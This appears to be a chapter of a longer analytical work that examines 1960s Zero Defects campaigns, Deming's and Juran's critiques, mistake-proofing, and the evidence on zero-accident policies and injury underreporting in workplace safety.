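American manufacturers adopted a zero goal about fifty years before American cities did. In the 1960s, defence contractors and military depots ran Zero Defects campaigns, which asked workers to pledge error-free work. The campaigns concerned faulty products rather than injuries, but the dispute over them also matters for safety because it was about how far workers can prevent bad results by taking more care.

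### From half the defects to none

Aircraft makers in the Second World War tolerated minor defects because mechanics could fix them during routine maintenance. Lockheed Martin's company history *Zero Defects* points out that a rocket cannot be brought back for repairs. The Martin Company, a predecessor of Lockheed Martin, was building the Pershing missile for the US Army in Orlando, Florida. Buyers of such equipment usually set an "acceptable quality level", the share of defective items they would tolerate. According to the trade website iSixSigma, Martin set out in 1961 to cut defects on the Pershing to half that level within six months. It beat this goal and in 1962 started a programme that aimed for zero defects.

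Lockheed Martin credits the idea of Zero Defects to Philip Crosby, the quality manager on the Pershing missile. Others credit James Halpin, the company's director of quality, who made it widely known with a book in 1966. *Development and Control of the Pershing Quality Program*, an engineering paper on the missile, gives its main lesson as "people will perform to the tolerance level of management". On this view, workers whose manager accepts one bad weld in a hundred will produce bad welds at that rate.

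Miller's master's thesis, *An Analysis of Zero Defects Programs and Employee Motivation* (1970), relies heavily on Halpin's book and describes his reasoning. Halpin argued that people excuse their own mistakes because everyone makes them, but do not excuse a dry cleaner who presses their trousers with the crease down the side. He believed that the number of errors people make depends on how important they think the task is. If he was right, an employer could reduce errors by convincing employees that their work matters.

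### What the campaigns asked for

The US Department of Defense's *A Guide to Zero Defects* (1965) explained how to run a campaign. The department insisted that programmes be voluntary and promised not to write them into contracts. An administrator would first look for the company departments where defects cost most and give each a numerical goal. After some weeks of posters, the company would hold a rally with speeches by managers, union leaders and customers. Workers could sign a pledge card there and receive a pin. Charts would then show each group's progress, but not each person's, because publishing poor individual results might cause resentment.

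The numerical goals were not zero. The department wanted them to be "attainable and realistic" and described them as steps towards the ultimate goal of no defects. Sweden later combined its zero vision with interim targets in much the same way.

Good workers received recognition rather than money, which might mean lunch with senior executives or a trip to see the product in use. Halpin opposed bonuses because paying extra for correct work would imply that management had never expected it.

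The campaigns also included a procedure called error-cause removal, which General Electric had developed. A worker who thought a tool or procedure was causing mistakes filled in a form, without having to suggest a remedy, and the supervisor had to correct the problem or explain why not. In one of the department's examples, a man who replaced fluorescent tubes carried his ladder on top of his cart of tubes and sometimes broke a few. He asked for hooks on the side of the cart for the ladder, and fewer tubes broke. In another, a sheet metal worker spoiled large sheets because his machine stood too close to a wall. His managers moved the large sheets to other machines until they could move the wall.

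According to the department, error-cause removal produced the most impressive and lasting achievements. Most of the causes that workers reported lay in tools, facilities and procedures under management's control. These reports do not show how many defects management caused overall, because the forms asked specifically about causes of that kind. Three years later, the preface to the Department of Defense's *Zero Defects* (1968), a collection of papers, took almost the opposite view. Without giving a count, it attributed the great majority of defects to "dispirited persons" who went wearily about their duties.

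### The savings companies reported

By 1970, companies of almost every size and industry had tried Zero Defects, some under names such as PRIDE ("Personal Responsibility In Daily Effort"). Miller collected the results some companies had reported.

| Organisation | Reported result | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Martin | 54% fewer defects, $1.65 million saved | First two years |
| Westinghouse Defense and Space Center | $192,000 saved | Six months |
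| Autonetics | 88% fewer Class A defects, 92% fewer Class B, 8% fewer Class C | First year |
| Lockheed | 41% fewer design errors, 47% fewer shipping and receiving errors | Not given |
| Naval Supply Center, Charleston | $400,000 saved | One year |
| A naval shipyard | Errors per week down from 43.8 to 13.2 | Before and after the launch |

The organisations measured these results themselves, and Miller took them from Halpin's book, a business magazine and a Navy newsletter. None of these had much reason to look for failures. Miller thought well of the programme, but found no published figures on its full cost or on error rates in later years.

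Some of the drops in defects are too large to be chance, but something other than the campaigns could have caused them. Administrators concentrated on departments with costly defects, so part of the improvement may be regression to the mean, as with rebuilt roads. Workers also make fewer mistakes as they get used to a new product, and the Pershing was new. No company reported a comparison with a similar plant that had no campaign.

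The Autonetics figures also leave out how many defects belonged to each class. If nine in ten were Class C, the total fell by only about 16%, even though defects in the other two classes fell by around 90%.

Miller also summarised three surveys of employees. In one company, 66% of respondents thought the programme was worth a great deal and 9% thought it was worth little. The share who felt free to submit ideas rose from 21% before the programme to 40%. At Goodyear Aerospace, researchers asked 125 men to rate the programme from 0 to 10. Production workers gave it an average of 6.4 and research staff 2.6. Half the men said it had not changed how they did their jobs, because they had always tried to do their best.

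At a naval ammunition depot in Indiana, the workshops most enthusiastic about Zero Defects had also improved most. Enthusiasm may have reduced errors, but workshops that were already improving would have received more praise, and so had more reason to like the programme.

Zero Defects went out of fashion in the 1970s, and carmakers revived it in the 1990s, largely through Crosby's influence. Nobody seems to have studied why companies dropped it. The Department of Defense had warned that a programme was harder to sustain than to start, because people lose interest once something is no longer new. Halpin advised companies to limit heavy publicity to four to six weeks a year, so that employees would not start to ignore it.

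The idea that zero-harm programmes grew out of these campaigns remains undocumented, but the two were occasionally combined. In 1988, British Steel's Teesside plant gave its workers training material headed "Zero Defect = Zero Accidents".

### Faults of the system

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers from 1950, made the best-known case against such campaigns in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. The tenth of his 14 points for managers, as worded in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, is to eliminate "slogans, exhortations, and targets for the workforce asking for zero defects". He believed that workers cannot control most causes of poor quality, and that such appeals therefore only turn them against managers.

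Graban (2017), in *Why “Quality Posters” Don’t Improve Quality (and Never Did)*, quotes Deming's response to a poster that called a worker's job a self-portrait and asked whether the worker would sign it. Deming said no, not if the employer supplies a defective canvas, the wrong paint and worn-out brushes. His complaint that posters are "directed at the wrong people" does not fit every poster. One of Martin's own, reproduced in Orlando Memory's *The Martin Marietta Orlando Presentations Department, circa 1960’s*, urged staff to design reliability into the Sprint missile, so it addressed the engineers.

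Deming accepted that a campaign could bring a brief improvement, because people would deal with a few obvious problems. He expected the improvement then to stop or even reverse, and the workers to recognise the campaign as a hoax. The reported savings come from the early stages of each programme, so they are equally consistent with Deming's account and with a lasting improvement. Only the later figures, which Miller could not find, would show whether the improvement lasted.

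Deming based his criticism on a distinction between two sources of variation. Common-cause variation comes from the system, including its materials, machines, lighting, training and procedures. It affects everyone who works there, and individual workers cannot remove it by trying harder. Special-cause variation comes from a particular event, such as someone setting a machine wrongly. Deming estimated that the system accounts for 94% of troubles and opportunities for improvement, and special causes for the other 6%.

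Deming's 94% is an estimate from experience, not a count. Joseph Juran, an engineer who also taught quality management in Japan, estimated that workers can control about a fifth of defects, roughly three times Deming's 6%. Both placed most of the responsibility on managers, much as Swedish road policy later placed it on system designers.

To distinguish the two kinds of variation, a manager can calculate control limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the average. A result outside the limits probably has a special cause, which someone should look for at once. A result inside them needs no explanation of its own, and a manager who demands one will waste time or blame the wrong person. A result inside the limits can still be bad, because a stable process can produce a high proportion of defects every day.

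The same reasoning applies to injuries. If a site averages four independent injuries a year, the standard deviation is 2 (√4) and the upper control limit is 10. A year with one injury and a year with seven could both occur at the same level of danger. A company that pays a bonus after the good year and reprimands the manager after the bad one may be reacting to chance.

Deming therefore also objected to numerical goals. According to *Out of the Crisis by Edwards Deming* (2019), a reader's summary of the book, he held that a stable system delivers whatever it can, and that a goal beyond its capability will not be reached. Hard goals improved performance in hundreds of experiments, but in most of them people could do better by trying harder or finding a better method, whereas Deming had in mind workers whose employer had already fixed the method, tools and materials. Whether a hard goal helps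 a building crew depends on which of these situations is closer to theirs.

### The red beads

Deming illustrated the argument in his seminars with a box of 4,000 wooden beads, 800 of them red. James R. Martin, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida, describes how six volunteers played workers whose job was to produce white beads. Each dipped a paddle with 50 hollows into the box and took it to inspectors, who counted the red beads as defects. The workers had to follow a rigid procedure and were not allowed to suggest improvements. Deming, as the manager, blamed them for the red beads.

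If every bead is equally likely to end up in the paddle, a worker can expect 10 red beads (50 × 0.2). The standard deviation is √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 2.83, so the control limits are:

10 ± 3 × 2.83 = 1.5 and 18.5

Any count from 2 to 18 red beads is therefore normal for this system. The chance of drawing no red beads is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. If six workers each made one draw a day, 250 days a year, they could expect a draw with no red beads about once every 47 years. A manager could improve these odds by buying a batch with fewer red beads, but a pledge from the workers would not change them.

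| Red beads in the box | Average red beads per draw | Chance of drawing none |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 10 | 0.0014% |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0% | 0 | 100% |

At a seminar in Massachusetts in February 1985, the 24 draws produced between 5 and 17 red beads. A worker called Pat drew 17 on the first "day" and 5 on the second. A manager who had shouted at Pat in between would have credited the shouting for the improvement. The six workers drew 71 red beads on the first day and 48 on the fourth. A company could have reported this as a 32% fall in defects, although nothing about the work had changed.

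Deming warned against assuming that the long-run average would be 10. Red and white beads differ slightly in size and weight, so one colour settles in the hollows more easily than the other. Over the years he used four paddles, which averaged 11.3, 9.6, 9.2 and 9.4 red beads. A manager should therefore calculate the limits from the results rather than from the contents of the box. In *Deming’s red bead experiment and mechanical sampling*, Edwards (1998) shows that the share of red beads in the draws is an unbiased estimate of the process's own defect rate. In the 1985 seminar, the average was 9.17 and the limits were about 1.0 and 17.4, so even Pat's 17 was just inside them.

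Deming decided in advance that the workers could not influence the result, so this is a demonstration, though people often call it an experiment. It shows what follows if all variation comes from the system, and how easily a manager can mistake chance for skill. It provides no evidence about how much variation in a real factory comes from the system. Some welders are better than others, and a tired or careless welder makes worse welds.

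The demonstration is also a better argument against pledges than against Zero Defects as a whole. The Department of Defense had itself written that workers could not eliminate errors caused by tools and procedures, however dedicated they were, and its programme would have let Pat report the red beads on a form.

Slogans may do little harm where managers also improve the work. A former Toyota manager told Graban that his plant held slogan competitions and hung safety banners, but responded to each problem by changing the process. Graban guessed that the posters made very little difference either way. Nobody seems to have tested this by randomly assigning workshops a pledge campaign, the error-cause forms, both or neither, and comparing their defects over several years.

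### Is the last defect worth preventing?

Juran objected to the goal of zero defects on economic grounds. Defects cost a company money through scrap, repairs and lost customers, but preventing them also costs money. He argued that each further defect usually costs more to prevent than the one before, so beyond some point the company spends more on prevention than it saves.

Suppose a factory makes 100,000 parts a year, each defective part costs 100 dollars, and prevention costs 1,000 dollars divided by the share of parts that are still defective.

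| Defective parts | Cost of defects | Cost of prevention | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | $200,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 0.5% | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,010,000 |

The cheapest defect rate is 1%, and no finite sum would eliminate defects entirely. If each defect cost 10,000 dollars, as it might in a missile, the cheapest rate would be 0.1%. A much lower defect rate is justified when each defect costs more, but not a rate of zero. Elvik makes the same kind of argument about the last few road deaths.

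Crosby disagreed about the cost of prevention. In *Quality Is Free* (1979), he argued that companies underestimate what poor quality costs them, and that doing the work correctly the first time is nearly always cheaper. Miller cites estimates by Armand Feigenbaum, another quality specialist, that give this some support. Feigenbaum put the cost of quality in American industry at 50–60 billion dollars a year, about 70% of it spent on failures, 25% on inspection and only 5% on prevention. He thought more prevention could save at least 12 billion. If so, most companies were spending too little on prevention, though Juran could still be right that they should stop short of zero defects.

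The result depends on how the cost of prevention rises as defects become rare. If the factory in the example could buy a $60,000 device that made the error impossible, zero defects would be the cheapest choice. Juran later accepted that automation could make perfect or near-perfect quality the most economical.

Crosby also replied to the charge that Zero Defects blamed workers. He said American industry had misunderstood it as a way to motivate them, when he had meant it as a standard for management. In his view, managers should state exactly what they require of a product, then either meet the requirement or officially change it, rather than let a batch through because it is nearly right.

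This only partly answers Deming's criticism. Crosby's own 14-step programme began with management's commitment, but it also included goal-setting, awards and a Zero Defects Day, at which employees committed themselves to the standard. Many companies could easily have copied the day without securing management's commitment.

Deming also thought that meeting requirements was too modest an aim. He wanted companies to keep reducing variation even when every part was within specification. He added that eliminating defects would not keep a company in business. The Deming Institute quotes him as saying that "No defects, no jobs, can go together". For example, a company that makes flawless carburettors will still lose its customers when carmakers switch to fuel injection.

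### Making the error impossible

The Japanese engineer Shigeo Shingo, who worked with Toyota, also aimed for zero defects, but through the design of the work. He assumed that people will forget things however careful they are, so he looked for simple devices to prevent mistakes or reveal them immediately. He called this *poka-yoke*, or mistake-proofing.

In an early case from 1961, workers at an electrical factory sometimes left out one of the two springs in a small switch. Their managers had told them to be more careful, which helped for a while. Shingo had them take two springs from the box and put them in a dish before starting each switch. If a spring was still in the dish after assembly, the worker knew at once that it was missing from the switch. Other devices, such as a fixture that a part fits into only the right way round, go further and make the error physically impossible.

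The dish works like a seat belt reminder and the fixture like a median barrier. The evidence that such devices eliminated defects comes mostly from Shingo and the companies he advised, so it is no more independent than the evidence for Martin's savings. But unlike a pledge, a device can be inspected to see whether it will prevent an error. An engineer can, for example, try to put a part into the fixture backwards.

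Each device deals only with the error it was designed for, so a factory that relies on Shingo's method needs its workers to report the remaining errors, as the man with the ladder did.

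## Studies of companies that aim for zero accidents

A company that aims for zero accidents can ask its workers to take more care, as the manufacturers of the 1960s did, or it can redesign the work, as Shingo did. Critics of zero harm think the goal pushes companies to exhort and punish workers. Its defenders reply that the companies they have studied do the opposite. Both sides cite studies of companies, but few of these studies count injuries, and fewer still compare companies with and without a zero goal.

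### A commitment or a number

In *The case for research into the zero accident vision* (2013), Zwetsloot, Aaltonen and colleagues noted that many companies with good safety reputations had adopted the vision, although scientists had hardly studied it. Their call for more research drew both studies and criticism. Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines answered the critics in *Vision Zero* (2017), which extends the idea from accidents to health and wellbeing. They hold that all work-related harm, including disease, is preventable, but they describe zero as a "journey" with no fixed deadline.

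Critics had argued that aiming for zero accidents means denying that risk is unavoidable, and that it multiplies paperwork, wastes investigators' time on trivial hazards and encourages managers to punish workers. Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines reply that the critics imagine only three ways to pursue zero: adding procedures, controlling behaviour more strictly and falsifying figures. They concede that the critics would be right about a company that only did more of what it already did. But in the companies they had studied, managers asked questions more than they gave orders, and workers had more say in safety than at other companies with good safety records.

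They concede even more in their list of ways to misuse the vision, which includes making zero a target, holding people accountable for reaching it, and judging success mainly by injury rates. Defenders and critics therefore agree that a manager should not lose a bonus over a single injury, but they disagree about how often companies with a zero goal use it this way, and neither side gives a count.

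In *Responses to the Vision Zero Articles*, the British construction researchers Sherratt and Dainty find the defence evasive. They ask why a company should not make zero its target if every accident is preventable. One answer is that a typist can avoid any particular error but will still make some in a year. They also ask why, if managers so easily mistake the vision for a target, its supporters don't drop the word "zero" and call the approach "Innovative Safety". That question is harder to answer, because a foreman sees the slogan on the site fence but not the academic paper that explains it.

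### A salvation story

Dekker, Long and Wybo (2015), in *Zero vision and a Western salvation narrative*, object to the idea behind the goal, which they trace to a Christian tradition that blames people's suffering on their own bad choices. Augustine held that evil comes from free will and is justly punished, and Calvin relied heavily on him. The German sociologist Max Weber later described a Protestant ethic in which hard work and success are signs of salvation. A manager who inherits this outlook will believe that a world without suffering is achievable and that a worker who gets hurt didn't try hard enough.

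One of their examples is a food warehouse where 150 workers loaded and unloaded trucks. Everyone received a prize, such as a $50 gift certificate, for each month nobody reported an injury. Management then added a rule that anyone who reported an injury had to wear a fluorescent orange vest for a week, so that colleagues could see whose report had lost them their prizes.

Dekker and colleagues would prefer companies to accept that some suffering will remain and to concentrate on relieving it, both for the injured and for "second victims", workers who feel guilty about an incident that harmed someone else. Second victims may need counselling and forgiveness more than an inquiry into what they did wrong.

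The warehouse example shows how a monthly zero target with a group prize can turn workers against an injured colleague. But Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines also reject such schemes, so the example is not evidence against a zero vision without a target. The history is also weak evidence against a zero vision, since an idea with religious roots may still prevent accidents. Japan, which has a different religious tradition, began its zero-accident campaign in 1973, before most Western companies began theirs.

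Blaming workers is also common where no zero goal exists. Dekker and colleagues refer to a Canadian study in which workplace inspectors issued more than two thirds of their citations to workers rather than employers. They also report that 96% of American aviation accidents between 1999 and 2006 were attributed largely to the flight crew. Neither figure compares organisations with and without a zero goal. Sweden's road policy combined a zero goal with less emphasis on individual blame. A company can also support injured workers while it tries to prevent the next injury.

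### What workers in 27 companies reported

*Success factors for the implementation of a Zero Accident Vision (ZAV)* (Zwetsloot, Kines and colleagues, 2015) is the largest survey of companies with a zero goal, and is directly relevant to the criticism that such companies blame their workers. The researchers studied 27 companies in seven European countries. They collected 8,819 questionnaires from managers and workers, interviewed people at the companies and held national workshops. The German accident insurers' association and the seven research institutes involved paid for the study.

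Twenty of the 72 questions matched questions in an international database covering more than 200 companies and sites.

| Subject of the questions | Number of questions | Workers at the 27 companies compared with the database |
|---|---:|---|
| Managers' priorities, workers' say in safety, fair treatment after accidents | 11 | Significantly better answers to all 11 |
| Safety attitudes within the work group | 9 | No consistent difference |

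Workers at the 27 companies were more likely to think that managers put safety first under production pressure, and that they looked for the causes of accidents rather than someone to blame. This is the best available evidence against the claim that zero goals lead to blame, but it is weak. A company that shames injured workers, for example by making them wear orange vests, is unlikely to let researchers question its staff. The effective sample is also smaller than the 8,819 answers, because colleagues share the same managers and the answers cover the practices of only 27 companies.

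The comparison may also understate the difference. Many of the companies in the database were leaders in safety, and nobody knows how many of them had a zero goal too.

Zwetsloot and colleagues selected 27 companies that were committed to zero accidents, and all of them scored very high on commitment. The researchers took this as strong support for the zero-accident vision as a basis for safety work. The scores confirm that the companies took the commitment seriously, but they don't show that it prevented any accidents. Scores for resilience, meaning readiness for unexpected events, were relatively low.

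Zwetsloot and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group, no data over time and no reliable accident rates to compare with the companies' practices. Their survey therefore describes how some companies with a zero goal treat their workers, but it can't show whether those workers are less likely to get hurt.

### Companies that were already safe

Members of the voluntary forum of Finnish workplaces reduced their rate of accidents that led to lost working time, while non-members were less successful on average. But Zwetsloot, Aaltonen and colleagues point out that members were already much safer than the national average when they joined.

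Regression to the mean cannot easily explain the members' improvement. If they had joined after a few lucky years, their accident rates should have risen afterwards. A more likely source of error is that companies joined because their managers cared about safety and would have kept improving their workplaces anyway. Researchers could check this by comparing members with equally safe non-members and looking at how fast each group was improving before the members joined.

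Even if the forum does reduce accidents, the zero goal might not be the reason. Members tell each other about their accidents, so a sawmill can learn that a certain type of guard is unreliable before one of its own workers loses a finger. A forum with the same meetings and a less ambitious goal might work just as well.

New Zealand Aluminium Smelters is the best-known success among single companies. It adopted the slogan "Our Goal is Zero" in 1990 and achieved a much lower accident rate than most smelters elsewhere. According to OSHwiki, it was named the world's safest smelter. Young described the case in a 2014 article, *From zero to hero*. Both sides of the dispute use the case to support their arguments. Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines cite it as evidence that companies with a zero goal look for technical and social innovations. Sherratt and Dainty point out that the smelter treated zero as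 a goal to reach, which defenders say companies should not do. They add that Young credited its success to "persistence with hierarchy of control methodology".

The hierarchy of controls is a standard ranking of safety measures. An employer should first try to remove a hazard, then replace it with something less dangerous, then put a barrier between it and the workers, and rely on rules and protective equipment only for the danger that remains. Safety engineers recommend this order whether or not a company has a zero goal. The goal may have made the smelter's managers keep working through these steps for longer, but we can't tell from a single company what they would have done without it. Researchers also had a reason to write about this smelter because it had done well, and some smelter would be the safest in the world whatever goals the industry set.

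A company's long-term improvement also needs to be compared with the national trend. Cooper's *The efficacy of industrial safety science constructs for addressing serious injuries* reports that in Britain, injuries that kept people off work for several days fell by about 66% between 1989/90 and 2018. A British factory that adopted a zero goal in 1990 and cut such injuries by 60% by 2018 would have done slightly worse than the country as a whole. Part of the national fall came from a 2012 rule change, after which employers had to report these injuries only if the worker was off for more than seven days, rather than three. The count dropped by 29,000 within a year. Deaths and serious injuries stayed at about 24,000 a year throughout, so a 60% cut in those would have been much better evidence of a factory's success.

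### Zero policies on British building sites

Sherratt and Dainty (2017), in *UK construction safety*, made the most direct comparison of companies with and without a zero goal. They used official accident data from 2011/12 to 2014/15 and reported that people working under a zero policy seemed slightly more likely to die or suffer a life-changing injury. They called this a possible "zero paradox" and urged caution.

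Sherratt and Dainty took the 20 largest British contractors by turnover and sorted them by what their websites said about zero accidents. Neucom, a firm of accident investigators, gives the counts in its critique *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020).

| | 9 companies with a zero policy | 11 companies without one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Major injuries | 214 | 135 |
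| Deaths and major injuries per £1 billion of turnover | 7 | 6 |

The result for deaths is based on only four deaths. The rates imply that companies with a zero policy had about 58% of the total turnover, with £31 billion (218 ÷ 7) compared with £22.5 billion for the others (135 ÷ 6). If a zero policy made no difference and deaths occurred at random in proportion to turnover, all four would be at companies with a zero policy about 11% of the time (0.58⁴).

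There are enough major injuries for a better test, but the difference is small. With these counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 7 to 6 about 16% of the time, even if every injury were independent. The rates are also rounded. A rate of 7 could be anything from 6.5 to 7.5, and a rate of 6 anything from 5.5 to 6.5, so the gap between the unrounded rates could be anywhere from zero to 36%.

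Incomplete reporting could also explain the gap. Cooper writes that after the 2012 change, companies wrongly recorded many serious injuries as less serious ones. If both groups were equally dangerous, but companies without a zero policy reported a share of their major injuries only 86% as large as the share the others reported, the recorded rates would be 6 for companies without a zero policy and 7 for those with one. But if zero policies led companies to hide injuries, as critics believe, the true gap would be larger than the recorded one.

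Turnover is also a poor measure of exposure to danger. A contractor that installs expensive hospital equipment earns more per hour of labour than one that mostly pours concrete, so it will have fewer injuries per billion pounds even if its sites are no safer. Injuries per hour worked would be a fairer measure. Contractors may also be more likely to adopt a zero policy because their work is more dangerous.

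Neucom mainly objects to sorting companies by their websites, which show what a company announces, not what happens on its work sites. Neucom cites a safety director at a major contractor who described his company's version of zero harm as window dressing for clients, while the company concentrated on the major risks.

Neucom also believes that three of the four deaths occurred at one contractor, Laing O'Rourke, between November 2013 and October 2014. The company had a programme called Mission Zero, so Sherratt and Dainty would have placed it in the zero group. Neucom argues that it belongs in the other group because a coroner, inspectors and judges later found serious failures in how it managed safety. Moving it would leave one death among the companies with a zero policy and three among those without, which reverses the result.

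The evidence on deaths therefore depends on how researchers classify a single company. But Neucom's correction is no fairer than the original classification. Neucom itself reports that the company's board had signed up to Mission Zero. Reclassifying the company because of what investigators found after the deaths means using the outcome to decide who had the policy, much as some advocates count an American city as committed to Vision Zero only if its deaths fall. Neucom is also not neutral, since it calls an organisation-wide commitment to a suitably defined zero the only way to approach safety. In a fair test, inspectors would rate how well every contractor carried out its policy before anyone looked at the injuries.

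One of the three deaths may also not belong in a comparison of building sites, because the man died in a factory when concrete panels fell on him.

Sherratt and Dainty compared only 20 companies and adjusted only for turnover, so Sidney Dekker, the lead author of the salvation paper, was far too generous when he wrote that they had done almost everything possible to control for other influences. Their data also don't justify calling the trend among some large companies to abandon zero "well-founded", as they did. The figures give no good reason to think that zero policies make building sites more dangerous, but they are evidence against any claim that such policies had made the largest British contractors much safer than their competitors.

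Laing O'Rourke was one of the companies that abandoned the target of zero accidents. Construction Management reported that in 2015 the company introduced an approach called "safety differently", which put preventing deaths ahead of preventing every injury. The construction union UCATT objected that "Small injuries are not small concerns for workers", who can lose significant pay because of them. Sweden had similarly given minor crashes on its roads a lower priority.

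### Eighty million hours without a death

Supporters of zero harm often point to the construction of the London 2012 Olympic venues. The Olympic Delivery Authority, the public body in charge, declared zero tolerance of unsafe and unhealthy conditions on its sites. Workers put in 80 million hours over five years, and nobody died. It was apparently the first Olympic building project of modern times without a death, and the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents gave the authority a special award.

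A project of that size with ordinary British safety standards would have had nearly an even chance of the same record. At 2,000 hours a year per worker, 80 million hours is 40,000 years of work. If 2 in every 100,000 construction workers die each year, the expected number of deaths is 0.8 (40,000 × 0.00002), and the chance of no deaths is e⁻⁰·⁸, or about 45%.

Two deaths per 100,000 is a round figure near the low end for British construction in those years. The rate was higher when the work began, probably above 3.

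| Deaths per 100,000 workers a year | Expected deaths in 80 million hours | Chance of none |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 30% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 20% |

Even at the highest of these rates, one project in five would finish without a death. The record is compatible with a site that was much safer than average or one that was more dangerous. A site with a true rate of 7.5 deaths per 100,000, more than three times the assumed industry rate, would still have had a 5% chance of no deaths. Workers at a site would have to put in about 300 million hours without a death, nearly four times as many as in London, to show with the usual degree of confidence that the site is safer than an industry with 2 deaths per 100,000.

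Most companies are far too small for such a test. A construction company with 500 employees and an average risk of fatal accidents can expect one death in 100 years. About 90% of such companies would get through any given decade without a death, so a ten-year record of zero deaths is almost no evidence of how safe a company is.

The London sites also had an unusually low accident rate for a building project. If the sites recorded injuries fully, this is better evidence of safety than the absence of deaths, because injuries are common enough for chance to matter less. But it does not show that zero tolerance was responsible, because the project also had a public client that cared about safety, prominent news coverage and a great deal to lose from a fatal accident. Earlier Olympic projects are a poor comparison, since other countries built them under different laws.

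### Separating the goal from the measures

None of these studies separates the effect of the zero goal from that of the measures companies adopt with it. Sherratt and Dainty, summarising Dekker, make the same complaint about research on zero goals in general.

The International Social Security Association's Vision Zero campaign asks companies to follow seven "golden rules", which include showing leadership, identifying hazards, setting targets, keeping machines safe and training workers. A company could follow all seven without mentioning zero. OSHwiki lists many official bodies that support Vision Zero at work, among them the International Labour Organization and the World Health Organization, but it gives no injury figures for the campaign's participants. It calls for more evidence on what reduces accidents.

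Any evaluation of the campaign would also have to allow for the general decline in workplace deaths. Fatal accidents at work in the European Union fell by about 70% between 1994 and 2020, or 4.5% a year. At that pace, the average company would have 17% fewer deaths after four years in the campaign even if joining made no difference.

Literature reviews cannot make up for gaps in the original studies. OSHwiki cites a 2022 review by Ahamad and colleagues that lists leadership, safety culture, communication, risk assessment, legal compliance and a safety management system as the most important features of companies with a zero accident vision. Well-run companies without the vision are likely to share most of these features. *Industrial Safety Strategies Supporting the Zero Accident Vision in High-Risk Organizations* (Blanco-Juárez and Buele, 2025) is a scoping review, which maps the research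 on a topic but does not estimate how much a policy reduces injuries.

A large employer could run the missing test of whether a zero goal itself reduces serious injuries. It would introduce the same machine guards, training and right to stop work at all its sites, then set a zero goal at only half of them, chosen at random. An insurer or hospital would count the serious injuries so that managers could not leave any out.

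The test would have to record about 640 serious injuries across two groups of equal size to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 20%. That is nearly twice as many injuries as Sherratt and Dainty had, and the test would need more if some sites were much more dangerous than others. Counting only deaths would be impractical, because at 2 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, each group would need about 18 million years of work.

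## Underreported injuries and major accidents at companies with good injury figures

An insurer or hospital would have to count the injuries in that experiment because employers' records leave many out. The number a company records depends on how many workers get hurt and what share of those injuries it logs. If 100 workers get hurt every year and the share logged falls from 80% to 40%, the recorded injury rate halves, although the work is as dangerous as before. A manager can meet a zero target by preventing injuries or by leaving them out of the log, and leaving them out is usually cheaper.

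### How an injury stays out of the log

American employers with more than ten employees must log any work injury that leads to time off work, restricted work, a job transfer, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid. Some low-risk industries are exempt. The recorded injury rate is the number of these injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year.

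A worker may not report an injury for fear of being disciplined or of losing colleagues a prize. A doctor may treat an injury less thoroughly to keep it out of the log, which includes cuts that need stitches but not those closed with adhesive strips. A manager may bring a worker with a broken foot back the next day to sit in an office. That injury still belongs in the log, but it doesn't count toward the narrower lost-time injury figure that many companies advertise.

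*Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), a review by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), includes a survey of doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who treat injured workers. Over a third said employers or workers had pressured them to undertreat an injury so that it would not need recording. One described a manager who took an injured worker from clinic to clinic until someone certified that first aid was enough. According to the Center for Effective Government's *OSHA Misses Injuries and Illnesses, GAO Says*, 67% had seen workers fear discipline for reporting an injury, and 46% thought this fear had at least a minor effect on the accuracy of employers' records. The survey measures how many practitioners had encountered the problem, and that share could be large even if employers hid few injuries.

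Concealing injuries is sometimes a crime. Dekker and colleagues describe a safety manager for a construction contractor at an American power utility who lied about injuries between 2004 and 2006. He failed to promptly record more than 80, including broken bones and torn ligaments, while the contractor collected $2.5 million in safety bonuses. A court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison, and the contractor paid back twice the bonuses. Nothing in their account indicates that the contractor had a zero goal.

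### How many injuries are missing

Researchers estimate the number of unrecorded injuries by matching employers' records against other sources. Rosenman and colleagues (2006) did this in Michigan, using workers' compensation claims among other records, and found that the national injury survey missed about two-thirds of work-related injuries and illnesses. Employers did not hide all of these, since the survey excludes the self-employed and small farms, for example, and some illnesses appear years after the work that caused them.

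Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, compared the official logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims from a shared insurance scheme. They also asked workers how seriously their company took safety. Companies whose workers reported a poor safety climate had left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% at companies with a good one.

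If a company with a poor climate and one with a better climate each had 100 eligible injuries, the first would log 19 and the second 53. A client comparing the two logs would conclude that the company with the poor climate was almost three times as safe. The study did not test zero goals, but its results mean that a low recorded rate can come from a workplace where people are afraid to speak up.

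### Prizes for no reported injuries

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), published three years after the agency's first review, examined incentives. From a survey of American manufacturers with more than ten workers, it estimated that 22% rewarded workers for low rates of reported injury or illness. About 74% of those gave rewards for having no reported injuries or illnesses, so roughly one in six manufacturers of this size rewarded workers for meeting something close to a zero target. Some of the pressure to adopt such schemes came from customers. Among manufacturers doing contract work, 38% of those whose clients had asked for their injury rate had such a scheme, compared with 13% of the others.

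Experts told GAO that rewards for low injury rates discourage reporting, especially when an injury is easy to hide, the reward is large or a whole team would lose it. They were much more confident than the research justifies. GAO found six American studies of safety incentives published between 2001 and 2011. Only two looked at reporting, and neither found an effect. One of these studied rewards for safe behaviour. The other studied rewards for low injury rates, but relied on what nurses in two states believed about reporting at their workplaces.

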